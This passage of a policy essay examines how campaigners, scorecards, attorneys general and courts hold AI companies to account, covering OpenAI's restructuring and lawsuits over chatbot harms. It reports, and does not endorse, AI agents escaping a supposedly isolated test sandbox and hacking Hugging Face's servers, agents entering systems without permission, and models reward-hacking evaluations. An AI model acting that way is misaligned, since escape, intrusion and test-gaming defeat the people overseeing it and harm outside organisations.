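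The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, so a company that documents its safety work well tends to score higher than one that does the same work but documents it less. A company unhappy with its grade could also question the judges' impartiality, since one of the seven, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which opposed OpenAI's restructuring in court.

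There is little proof that a bad grade has changed what any company does. The best candidate for such a change is Anthropic's whistleblowing policy. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) suggested fairly easy ways for companies to raise their scores, and for Anthropic it suggested publishing a full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two of the nine companies that had published one. The timing fits, but Anthropic may have acted for other reasons, such as the example of its closest rival.

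Meta is a weaker case. It published a fuller safety framework and rose from sixth place to fourth, but the institute itself said companies were adding detail to their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Z.ai had indicated by December 2025 that it was developing a plan for existential risk, but in July 2026 it again got an F for existential safety. Neither Z.ai nor Mistral had published the framework it promised in Seoul. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that the poor grades were due to a lack of regulation, which lets competition override caution.

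Newer scorecards test the models themselves. On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched an index described in its *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index rates how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a developer can't get a good score by making its model refuse everything. The same month Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker that measures, among other things, how often a model cheats on a task by exploiting a loophole in the scoring. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

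Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that such comparisons will set off a "race to the top". They may well do so where developers compete for business customers, who benefit directly from a model that attackers can't easily hijack. But people can't learn from a test of a finished model whether its developer would hold back the next one if it proved too dangerous.

### When a company withdraws its promise

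Anthropic had been the clearest about when it would pause development. In its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged to do so if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead offered more disclosure, including published safety roadmaps and risk reports checked by outside reviewers.

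A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But that was just as true when Anthropic made the pledge, and many people took the pledge as evidence that the company would accept that risk. One expert on the Future of Life Institute panel wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute asked the company to reverse the change. It also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their own pause commitments, some citing what competitors might do.

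This barely affected the grades. Anthropic's overall score fell by 0.01 points, and its mark for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-. The experts judged the whole document, and the rest of it was more detailed than any other company's. That is a defensible way to grade a policy, but it gives a company little reason to keep its most demanding promise if it can make up the lost marks with better documentation elsewhere.

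Critics could have used the Seoul commitments against Anthropic too, since it had promised there not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep within its thresholds. Anthropic could reply that the same text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. The critics' argument is stronger, because that clause covers how a company meets the commitments, and a company that goes ahead with an intolerable risk is no longer meeting them. But no body exists to settle the question, so even a campaigner who is right about the wording can only use publicity against the company.

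Withdrawing a promise often does a company less damage than breaking it. A company that breaks a promise can face a new accusation every time it releases a model, while withdrawing it brings one round of bad press. The company can also choose when to withdraw, and will probably do so before the promise has started to constrain it. Campaigners might do better to ask in advance for terms of withdrawal, such as six months' notice or the consent of an outside body. They don't appear to have made this a central demand so far.

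Within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Hassabis has said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all of these offers depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. The companies have not said what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide. On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to pace development for as long as safety requires, but he set no threshold. An outside group could in principle catch Anthropic breaking its old pledge, but it would struggle to show that a company had broken any of these newer promises.

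California's frontier AI law can make safety policies harder to abandon because it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. A complaint that OpenAI broke the law has given campaigners a chance to hold a company to its own policy through the law as well as publicity.

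## The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI could not change its legal structure as freely as an AI company can change its safety policy, because a charity controlled OpenAI and state attorneys general supervise charities.

### Why two state officials had a say

A charity's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. If they don't, its intended beneficiaries usually can't sue, and the attorney general acts for them. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents its beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes those beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

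California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority because OpenAI operates and holds assets in his state. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites a state law that makes him responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of nonprofits from other states. In an early letter to his office, Public Citizen pointed out that he could ask a court to dissolve a nonprofit that failed to carry out its purposes. OpenAI therefore wanted both officials to promise not to object to its plans.

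Both attorneys general were investigating before the main petitions reached them. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI meant to restructure. Bonta's investigation seems to be older. He said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (28 October 2025) that it had run for "the last year and a half", which puts its start around April 2024, months before OpenAI announced a plan. On 6 December 2024 his office wrote to ask how OpenAI intended to move assets out of the nonprofit. The Markup (2025) reported that his office also reminded OpenAI in the letter that its founding documents "irrevocably dedicated" those assets to its charitable purpose.

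### What the December 2024 plan would have changed

Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit owned a management company that ran the for-profit business. The business's operating agreement, which bound every investor and employee, put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Profits above the investors' caps belonged to the nonprofit. Altman told Congress in 2023 that the nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI) once OpenAI built it.

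On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, which would run the company without the nonprofit. The nonprofit would have received shares, spent its money on health care, education and science, and had no more say over OpenAI's models than any other minority shareholder.

OpenAI wanted to restructure because its investors wanted it to. It complained in the announcement that its structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reports that tens of billions of dollars from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the restructuring. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) reports in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that SoftBank could take back $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if the restructuring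 did not go ahead.

This gave the campaigners a deadline, which The Midas Project had lacked against Cognition. OpenAI's own investors had set it. An attorney general could hurt the company without winning a lawsuit, because a long enough delay would have cost it billions.

### Two petitions with different demands

On 9 April 2025 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition petitioned Bonta. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) named the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity as the coalition's leaders and described the petition as a formal step requiring Bonta to respond. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets be used for private profit.

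The coalition wanted Bonta to halt the conversion until he had calculated the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent nonprofits. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* put the value at up to $300 billion. The petitioners' precedent was the state's action in the 1990s to protect the charitable assets of nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies.

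The coalition's leaders wanted assets built up for the public to stay with the public, although headlines said that they wanted to block the conversion. Fred Blackwell, chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation, told Politico that this "isn't about trying to stop the conversion", according to the foundation's *News Round-Up*. On this view, OpenAI could become an ordinary company if it paid a fair price.

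*Not for Private Gain*, an open letter dated 17 April 2025, argued that no price could compensate OpenAI's nonprofit for losing control of the company. Fortune covered the letter six days later in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025). The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart.

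One legal argument against the restructuring starts from the exact wording of OpenAI's purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose, and OpenAI's charter says the mission would also succeed if someone else built it well. The argument then relies on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case in which the court held that people who run a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. An act that plainly threatens the purpose exceeds the corporation's legal powers and does not bind the charity, even if directors with no personal stake approved it.

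The letter then argues that control of a leading AI company is the most valuable thing the nonprofit could have for this purpose, and that the proceeds from selling it could not buy comparable influence. It gives the example of an imaginary nonprofit, devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology, that controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943 and sold it to a business to fund other good works. Whatever the price, that nonprofit would have given up its purpose.

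OpenAI had a reasonable answer to this. Control of a company that has run out of money and fallen behind is worth little, so a board might think that weaker control of a leading company would serve the mission better. The letter replies that this argument assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI gets to AGI before its rivals, and that the company's record gave little reason to believe that. For example, OpenAI had reportedly rushed safety tests and had broken a promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team. Its duty to the public was what most distinguished it from its rivals, and the plan would remove that duty.

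The dispute depended on a forecast about money and competition as well as on law, and directors generally know more about their organization's finances than outsiders do. The letter's objection was stronger on the question of why attracting investors required the nonprofit to lose control. OpenAI had said mainly that investors disliked the complicated profit caps, which it could have removed without ending the nonprofit's control. No court had to decide whether *Oberly* ruled out the December plan, because OpenAI soon dropped it.

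Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor, was also fighting the restructuring. He had sued OpenAI in federal court and offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, an offer OpenAI dismissed as a tactic to disrupt its fundraising. He also asked California for relator status, which would have let him sue in the state's name. The state refused in a decision served on 14 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that Bonta's office did not see how Musk's action served the public interest. The nonprofits were asking for some of the same things, but they were easier for a public official to listen to because they had no rival company to promote.

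### The reversal of 5 May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would control it and own a large share. OpenAI said its board had decided this after consulting civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Delaware attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The campaigners' influence is harder to judge, since the officials were already investigating when the petitions arrived.

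SoftBank did not seem worried. Its finance chief told investors that from its perspective "nothing has really changed", according to Lovely. The campaigners began to suspect the same thing. On 12 May the group behind the letter, which had taken the letter's title as its name, wrote to the attorneys general again. Not For Private Gain (2025) found that the only difference OpenAI had publicly stated between the old plan and the new one was the word "control", which OpenAI had not explained.

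The group worried that the power to appoint and dismiss a public benefit corporation's directors would not be enough for the nonprofit to put the mission first. Those directors have to weigh shareholders' returns no matter who appoints them, so if the nonprofit fired one for putting profit first, the replacement might have to make the same choice. The attorneys general supervise only the nonprofit, so they would lose influence over the business to the same extent as the nonprofit did.

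The follow-up letter asked for the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding legal document) to state that directors owed their first duty to the mission. It also asked for contractual powers that would let the nonprofit enforce that duty, including the power to fire executives and directors, or for another equally strong enforcement system. These requests were specific enough for a state lawyer to copy into an agreement, unlike the general plea in April to stop the plan.

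### OpenAI's reply to the petitioners

OpenAI's lawyers answered the April petition on 15 May in a letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The letter became public when a coalition leader passed it to Lovely. It supplied one missing detail, that the nonprofit would be able to remove the company's directors at any time and for any reason.

OpenAI's legal defence rests on a narrow view of what the nonprofit owned. OpenAI said the charitable assets were principally the nonprofit's financial stake in the business. It said the nonprofit had received that stake in 2019 in exchange for assets that an independent valuation found to be of equal value, and still held it. OpenAI therefore argued that nobody had diverted any assets or breached a charitable trust. The letter also argued that charities often own businesses, citing the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary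 develops Firefox. It rejected the comparison with health providers because California has a special statute for health facilities.

This is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI had already given its assets away. It is a weaker answer to *Not for Private Gain*, which had complained that OpenAI's plan put no value on control. If control is itself something the charity holds for the public, the charity can keep every share and still suffer a large loss.

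OpenAI also faulted the petitioners for saying that it proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. That was its plan when they wrote, and OpenAI changed it nearly four weeks later. The letter repeatedly linked critics to Musk, naming him nearly twenty times by Lovely's count, and said the petitioners' positions echoed those of competitors who would profit from OpenAI's downfall. Meanwhile, OpenAI's representatives were emailing members of the coalition to propose a partnership built on trust. Not For Private Gain replied that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from one. OpenAI later set up a $50 million fund for nonprofits and subpoenaed several of its critics.

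### The October 2025 agreements

Negotiations continued until the autumn. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the finances. California signed its agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day. OpenAI then immediately completed the restructuring.

The agreements require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings. The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter.

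The table compares the result with the earlier structure and the December plan. It draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), published that November.

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests come first | The mission, ahead of profit | Directors balance the two | The mission on safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two |
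| Safety committee's power to halt a release | Yes, as part of the nonprofit's board | None for the nonprofit | Yes, and the committee stays with the nonprofit |
| Appointing the board | The nonprofit's board managed the business | No control for the nonprofit | The nonprofit alone appoints directors; it can remove them, and so can two-thirds of shareholders, within limits |
| OpenAI's charter | Took precedence over profit | Not mentioned | The company adopts it as its principles, but it is not in the certificate of incorporation |
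| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right for the nonprofit |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2% (reported), plus all profits above the caps | Reported 9% to 19%, about $30 billion | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |

The range of 9% to 19% comes from dividing a rumoured $30 billion by two valuations of OpenAI, $340 billion and $157 billion. OpenAI never announced the $30 billion figure, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

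It is also uncertain whether the nonprofit is richer than it would have been under the old structure, because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps let investors and the nonprofit's 2% stake share the first $1 trillion of profits, after which everything went to the nonprofit. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $20 billion under the old rules and would receive $260 billion with a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $9 trillion under the old rules and would receive $2.6 trillion with the new stake. The two arrangements would give it the same amount at a payout of about $1.3 trillion. (These figures exclude the right to extra shares and any dilution.) In exchange for a much larger share of an ordinary success, the nonprofit has given up most of its claim on the kind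 of extraordinary success that OpenAI's founders had in mind when they created the caps.

### Three verdicts on the deal

Not For Private Gain concluded that the result still conflicted with OpenAI's charitable mission but was "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal. It considered the rule on safety decisions the most important gain and called the loss of the nonprofit's claim to AGI "poignant". Public Citizen rejected the deal on the day it was announced, calling it "impermissible" because it subordinated the nonprofit to the for-profit business. OpenAI said the nonprofit had remained in control throughout and would be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success.

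The first two groups disagree mainly about what to compare the terms with. The agreements restored a good deal compared with the December plan, but they removed the nonprofit's direct management of the business, the caps and the claim to AGI, all of which existed under OpenAI's earlier structure. OpenAI's statement that the nonprofit stayed in control is accurate about who appoints the board, but it leaves out how much less the nonprofit controls day to day.

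EyesOnOpenAI got less of what it asked for than Not For Private Gain did. The coalition wanted the assets to go to charities independent of OpenAI, but they stayed with the OpenAI Foundation, most of whose directors also run the company.

The agreements also have a weakness that has received little attention. Under California's version, the nonprofit's control is protected only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board can decide to give up. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general 21 days before it agrees to a change of control. He could then go to court, but he has no veto under the agreement.

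### The first year

In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked whether OpenAI was complying with twenty commitments in the deal. It judged OpenAI compliant on five, such as keeping its headquarters in California. It presumed compliance on eight more, largely because no public information suggested otherwise. It found three potential breaches and one case of partial compliance, and could not reach a conclusion on another commitment. The remaining two were not yet due.

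The best evidence that the safety committee has some effect is Kolter's testimony in Musk's suit in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. These delays suggest that the committee is more than a formality. But he gave few details about the reasons for them, and a company might accept a short delay far more readily than a cancelled release.

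The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was harder to assess. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity by its agents to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server, the company patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. These look like decisions in which directors may consider only the mission, but it is not publicly known whether the committee heard about any of them beforehand. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation into the attack, but it has not published the document that defines the committee's authority or said what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. The group could therefore describe OpenAI only as potentially in breach.

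It also found no sign that the nonprofit had any staff to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit's main remaining power is over safety.

The nonprofit's grantmaking has also been slow. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, while holding a stake worth nearly $200 billion. A private foundation with a stake of that size would have to spend 5% a year, or about $10 billion.

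The agreements also required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serving only on the nonprofit's board. In July it added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are OpenAI customers, but put them on both boards. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, to the nonprofit's board alone. Two of the eleven directors now serve only on the nonprofit's board.

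Critics have accepted that this meets the requirement, and it clearly meets Delaware's, which asks for two such directors. California's wording is stricter, requiring at least one "current" director besides the committee's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means a director at the time of the agreement, then someone already on both boards should have left the company's board, which would have reduced the number of shared directors and not just their proportion. The state may well read the word more loosely.

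In October 2026, a year after the deal, critics published the OpenAI Report Card. The critics appear to be the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, since they quote a letter they sent to Bonta in May 2026, and the coalition sent him a letter that month with almost the same wording. The OpenAI Report Card found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and suggested that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The timing is suggestive, but a director with his background can ask the same questions whatever the reason for his appointment. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

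The report card is less careful in places than Not For Private Gain's review. It accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, but the review found the mission unchanged since the restructuring. The clause in the founding documents that *Not for Private Gain* quoted in 2025 did not contain the word "safe". The report card's criticism is better supported when it lists the safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved, although the agreements did not require OpenAI to keep those teams.

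### What Musk's suit added

Musk's suit went to trial in spring 2026 but did not undo the restructuring. In September the nonprofit still held its special shares, and the company had not amended its founding documents. The trial was more useful to the campaigners as a source of evidence, because OpenAI's directors testified under oath and its internal messages became part of the court record.

Much of that evidence concerned money. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally held shares. Altman also had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company that was in talks to sell power to OpenAI. In total, he held more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. The OpenAI Report Card calls this a pattern of self-dealing.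 The stakes make it important to know how the board handled the conflicts, but OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. The stakes alone don't prove that OpenAI paid too much or chose the wrong supplier.

The coalition used the evidence in its May 2026 letter to Bonta. Among other evidence, the letter cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, which the coalition said raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. The Economic Security Project asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and a new review of whether the Foundation's governance protects those assets. The first request is close to what the coalition asked for in April 2025. Bonta no longer has a pending deal to block, but he keeps some leverage because his promise not to object depended on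 OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. He sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over the Hugging Face attack.

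## Regulatory complaints, attorneys general and lawsuits

OpenAI's charitable parent gave two attorneys general unusual power over the company. For AI companies in general, officials mostly rely on consumer protection law. It applies to any business, and anyone can ask officials to enforce it.

### From complaint to court

A complaint to an agency is a letter with evidence attached. In the United States, anyone can send one to a state attorney general or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, without a lawyer and without having been harmed. The agency doesn't have to act on it, and the company doesn't have to respond. Officials can open an investigation after a complaint, a news story or a company's own announcement draws their attention. Until they issue a subpoena, the company can usually decline to answer questions.

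A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and the FTC's version is called a civil investigative demand. The company can ask a court to narrow it, and the agency can ask a court to enforce it. Only a suit can end in an order for the company to pay or change its practices, and the agency has to prove its case to a judge.

Groups without subpoena power often use other people's evidence. Public Citizen announced in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* that it had again urged Bonta to review OpenAI's nonprofit status, this time citing claims from Musk's lawsuit. The letter required few resources, but Bonta was free to ignore it.

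The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic show how much more information an agency can get. It sent them on 14 October 2026, and each ran to more than 50 pages, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The companies must hand over marketing materials, privacy policies and records of incidents in which their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) entered corporate and government systems without permission. The FTC also plans to question the companies' top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It can use the documents to compare what the companies told consumers with what happened. It has to prove only that a claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, not that the company knew the claim was false.

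### A claimed breach of California's frontier AI law

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about whether they do. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under it, so an outside group that spots a breach has to persuade him to act or the press to cover it.

The Midas Project tried this in February 2026, days after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said the model had reached the "high" threshold but that OpenAI did not appear to have used those safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but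 said it had clarified in the safety report published with the model that a high cybersecurity rating does not always require the extra safeguards.

OpenAI may well have meant that all along. But if a developer can decide what its framework means on the day it releases a model, a legal duty to follow the framework will rarely constrain it. Nine months later Bonta did sue OpenAI, but over a different episode and under much older laws.

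### Unfair competition and public nuisance

One of those laws is California's unfair competition law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks almost any other law, so a plaintiff can use the unfair competition law to enforce rules from other laws. "Fraudulent" covers statements likely to mislead the public, and the state does not have to show that a customer lost money by believing them. Florida and many other states have similar laws against deceptive practices.

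A public nuisance is conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as polluting a river. A judge can order whoever caused it to clean it up. Lawyers have also brought nuisance claims over products, with mixed results. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making and selling lawful products. That reasoning would weaken a nuisance claim about selling ChatGPT more than one about AI agents breaking into other people's computers.

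The potential penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and has so far named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company. If the judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted a violation for each of a million Californians who read a misleading safety statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost it more than either penalty.

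### Chatbots and young people

Bereaved families brought the first cases that put AI companies under serious legal pressure. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide methods with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The next month the FTC sent information requests to OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI, Snap and Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Jacobs reports in *FTC investigates OpenAI, Meta, Google over potential chatbot harm* that the agency wanted to know how the companies design their chatbots' personas, make money from users' attention and protect children. Character.AI pointed to a youth mode that restricts inappropriate content and to notices telling users that the characters are fictional.

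In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle a suit linked to a teenager's suicide in 2024, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). A settlement spares the family a trial but gives later plaintiffs no ruling to rely on.

OpenAI has fought the families of people killed in an April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The alleged gunman had used ChatGPT. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Whether ChatGPT is a product matters because American law holds makers of defective products to a stricter standard than ordinary carelessness. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI asked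 the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had prosecutors review the accused gunman's chat logs and opened a criminal investigation in April 2026. On 1 June he sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing them of deceptive trade practices, negligence, selling a defective product and creating a public nuisance. The suit appears to be the first of its kind by a state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Uthmeier is seeking penalties and an order barring OpenAI from collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court.

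Eight more states, with attorneys general from both parties, sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts, so the outcomes could differ. They accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe for young people while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged users to harm themselves. Besides penalties and damages, the states want the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Some also want it to delete data it collected from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. OpenAI replied that it had added protections such as parental controls and break reminders, and would keep improving them.

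The states' demand that OpenAI stop developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values fits awkwardly with their other demands. Judges usually tailor an order to the wrong a plaintiff has proved. Evidence that a chatbot gave a teenager terrible advice may justify changes to the chatbot, but it is a weak basis for ordering how OpenAI trains models that nobody outside the company can use yet. However, the states also cite cybersecurity incidents, the most serious of which took place in July.

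### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running experimental models through a security test in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models' agents exploited a software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's account, as reported by IBTimes UK. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control of them only days later, after Hugging Face reported the attack. It announced the incident on 21 July.

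OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and work together through unapproved channels. California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls it foreseeable. His lawyers allege that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from the models it experiments on, tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. Foreseeability matters legally because a company is much harder to hold liable for an accident it could not have foreseen.

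In a letter to OpenAI on 4 August, a group of attorneys general, including the Iowa Attorney General (2026), complained that the company had never confirmed that its isolated environment was actually isolated. They thought OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

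### Suits over the training of new models

After the attack, officials and campaigners began asking courts to control how companies develop models as well as how they sell them. Their demands went furthest in Florida and in the nonprofits' suit.

| Case | What it would change about new models | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's motion, 28 September | OpenAI could develop none without independent safeguards and approval | Still before the judge in mid-November |
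| Eight states' suits, 14 October | OpenAI could develop no self-improving models unless it ensured they were aligned with human values | No ruling |
| FTC demands, 14 October | Nothing yet | Investigation open, no violation announced |
| Four nonprofits' suit, 12 November | Five developers could develop or deploy none | No ruling; existing products unaffected |
| California's suit, 16 November | OpenAI would have to develop and test them safely | No ruling |

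Uthmeier based his motion on statements by people in the AI industry. He quoted Altman, who had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep control of them. He also quoted Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in protest. Uthmeier wrote that OpenAI had asked the government "to tie them to the mast" and that he was obliging, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

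Altman's remarks are better evidence that AI is dangerous than that OpenAI broke Florida law. OpenAI can also consistently favour a rule for every developer and oppose one for itself alone. Its spokesman said much the same, and added that the company had already paused training of its most capable models. A judge may therefore see less urgency in ordering a pause. But OpenAI could end its own pause at any time, while Florida wants to require an outsider's approval for as long as the case lasts. The order might also have limited reach. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* pointed out that the Florida law behind the motion allows injunctions that are effective "throughout the state". OpenAI's headquarters are in San Francisco.

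The nonprofits sued in San Francisco under the unfair competition law. They are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the children's safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They accuse the five companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including computers. Like Uthmeier, they cite executives' own warnings about catastrophe.

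The plaintiffs have not settled on one condition for ending the freeze. In the press release, which the Orlando Advocate published as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's director wants the freeze to last until the technology is under control and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future". A court could perhaps judge the first condition with expert help, but the second is a question for voters. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies had not answered reporters when the news broke.

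California's case is narrower and has better evidence. Bonta sued only OpenAI, in its home state, over events the company has largely admitted. He accuses it of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a nuisance. He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office, and that every major lab faces the same problem.

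Bonta's investigation has already led OpenAI to disclose that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Campaigners could not have compelled that disclosure. Bonta has called these "80 known incidents", but the figure is OpenAI's own count of the times it lost control, and most may not have been cyberattacks.

### What could stop them

A state can sue under its own consumer law, but private groups must show standing, meaning a personal stake that entitles them to a ruling. Since 2004, California's unfair competition law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to address the threat from AI. Their argument has support in a 2023 case brought by a doctors' association against the insurer Aetna, in which California's supreme court accepted staff time as a loss, provided that the time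 was not spent on the lawsuit itself. The nonprofits will still have to show how each of the five companies caused the diversion. A judge could also decline the case on the grounds that legislators should decide whether to freeze an industry.

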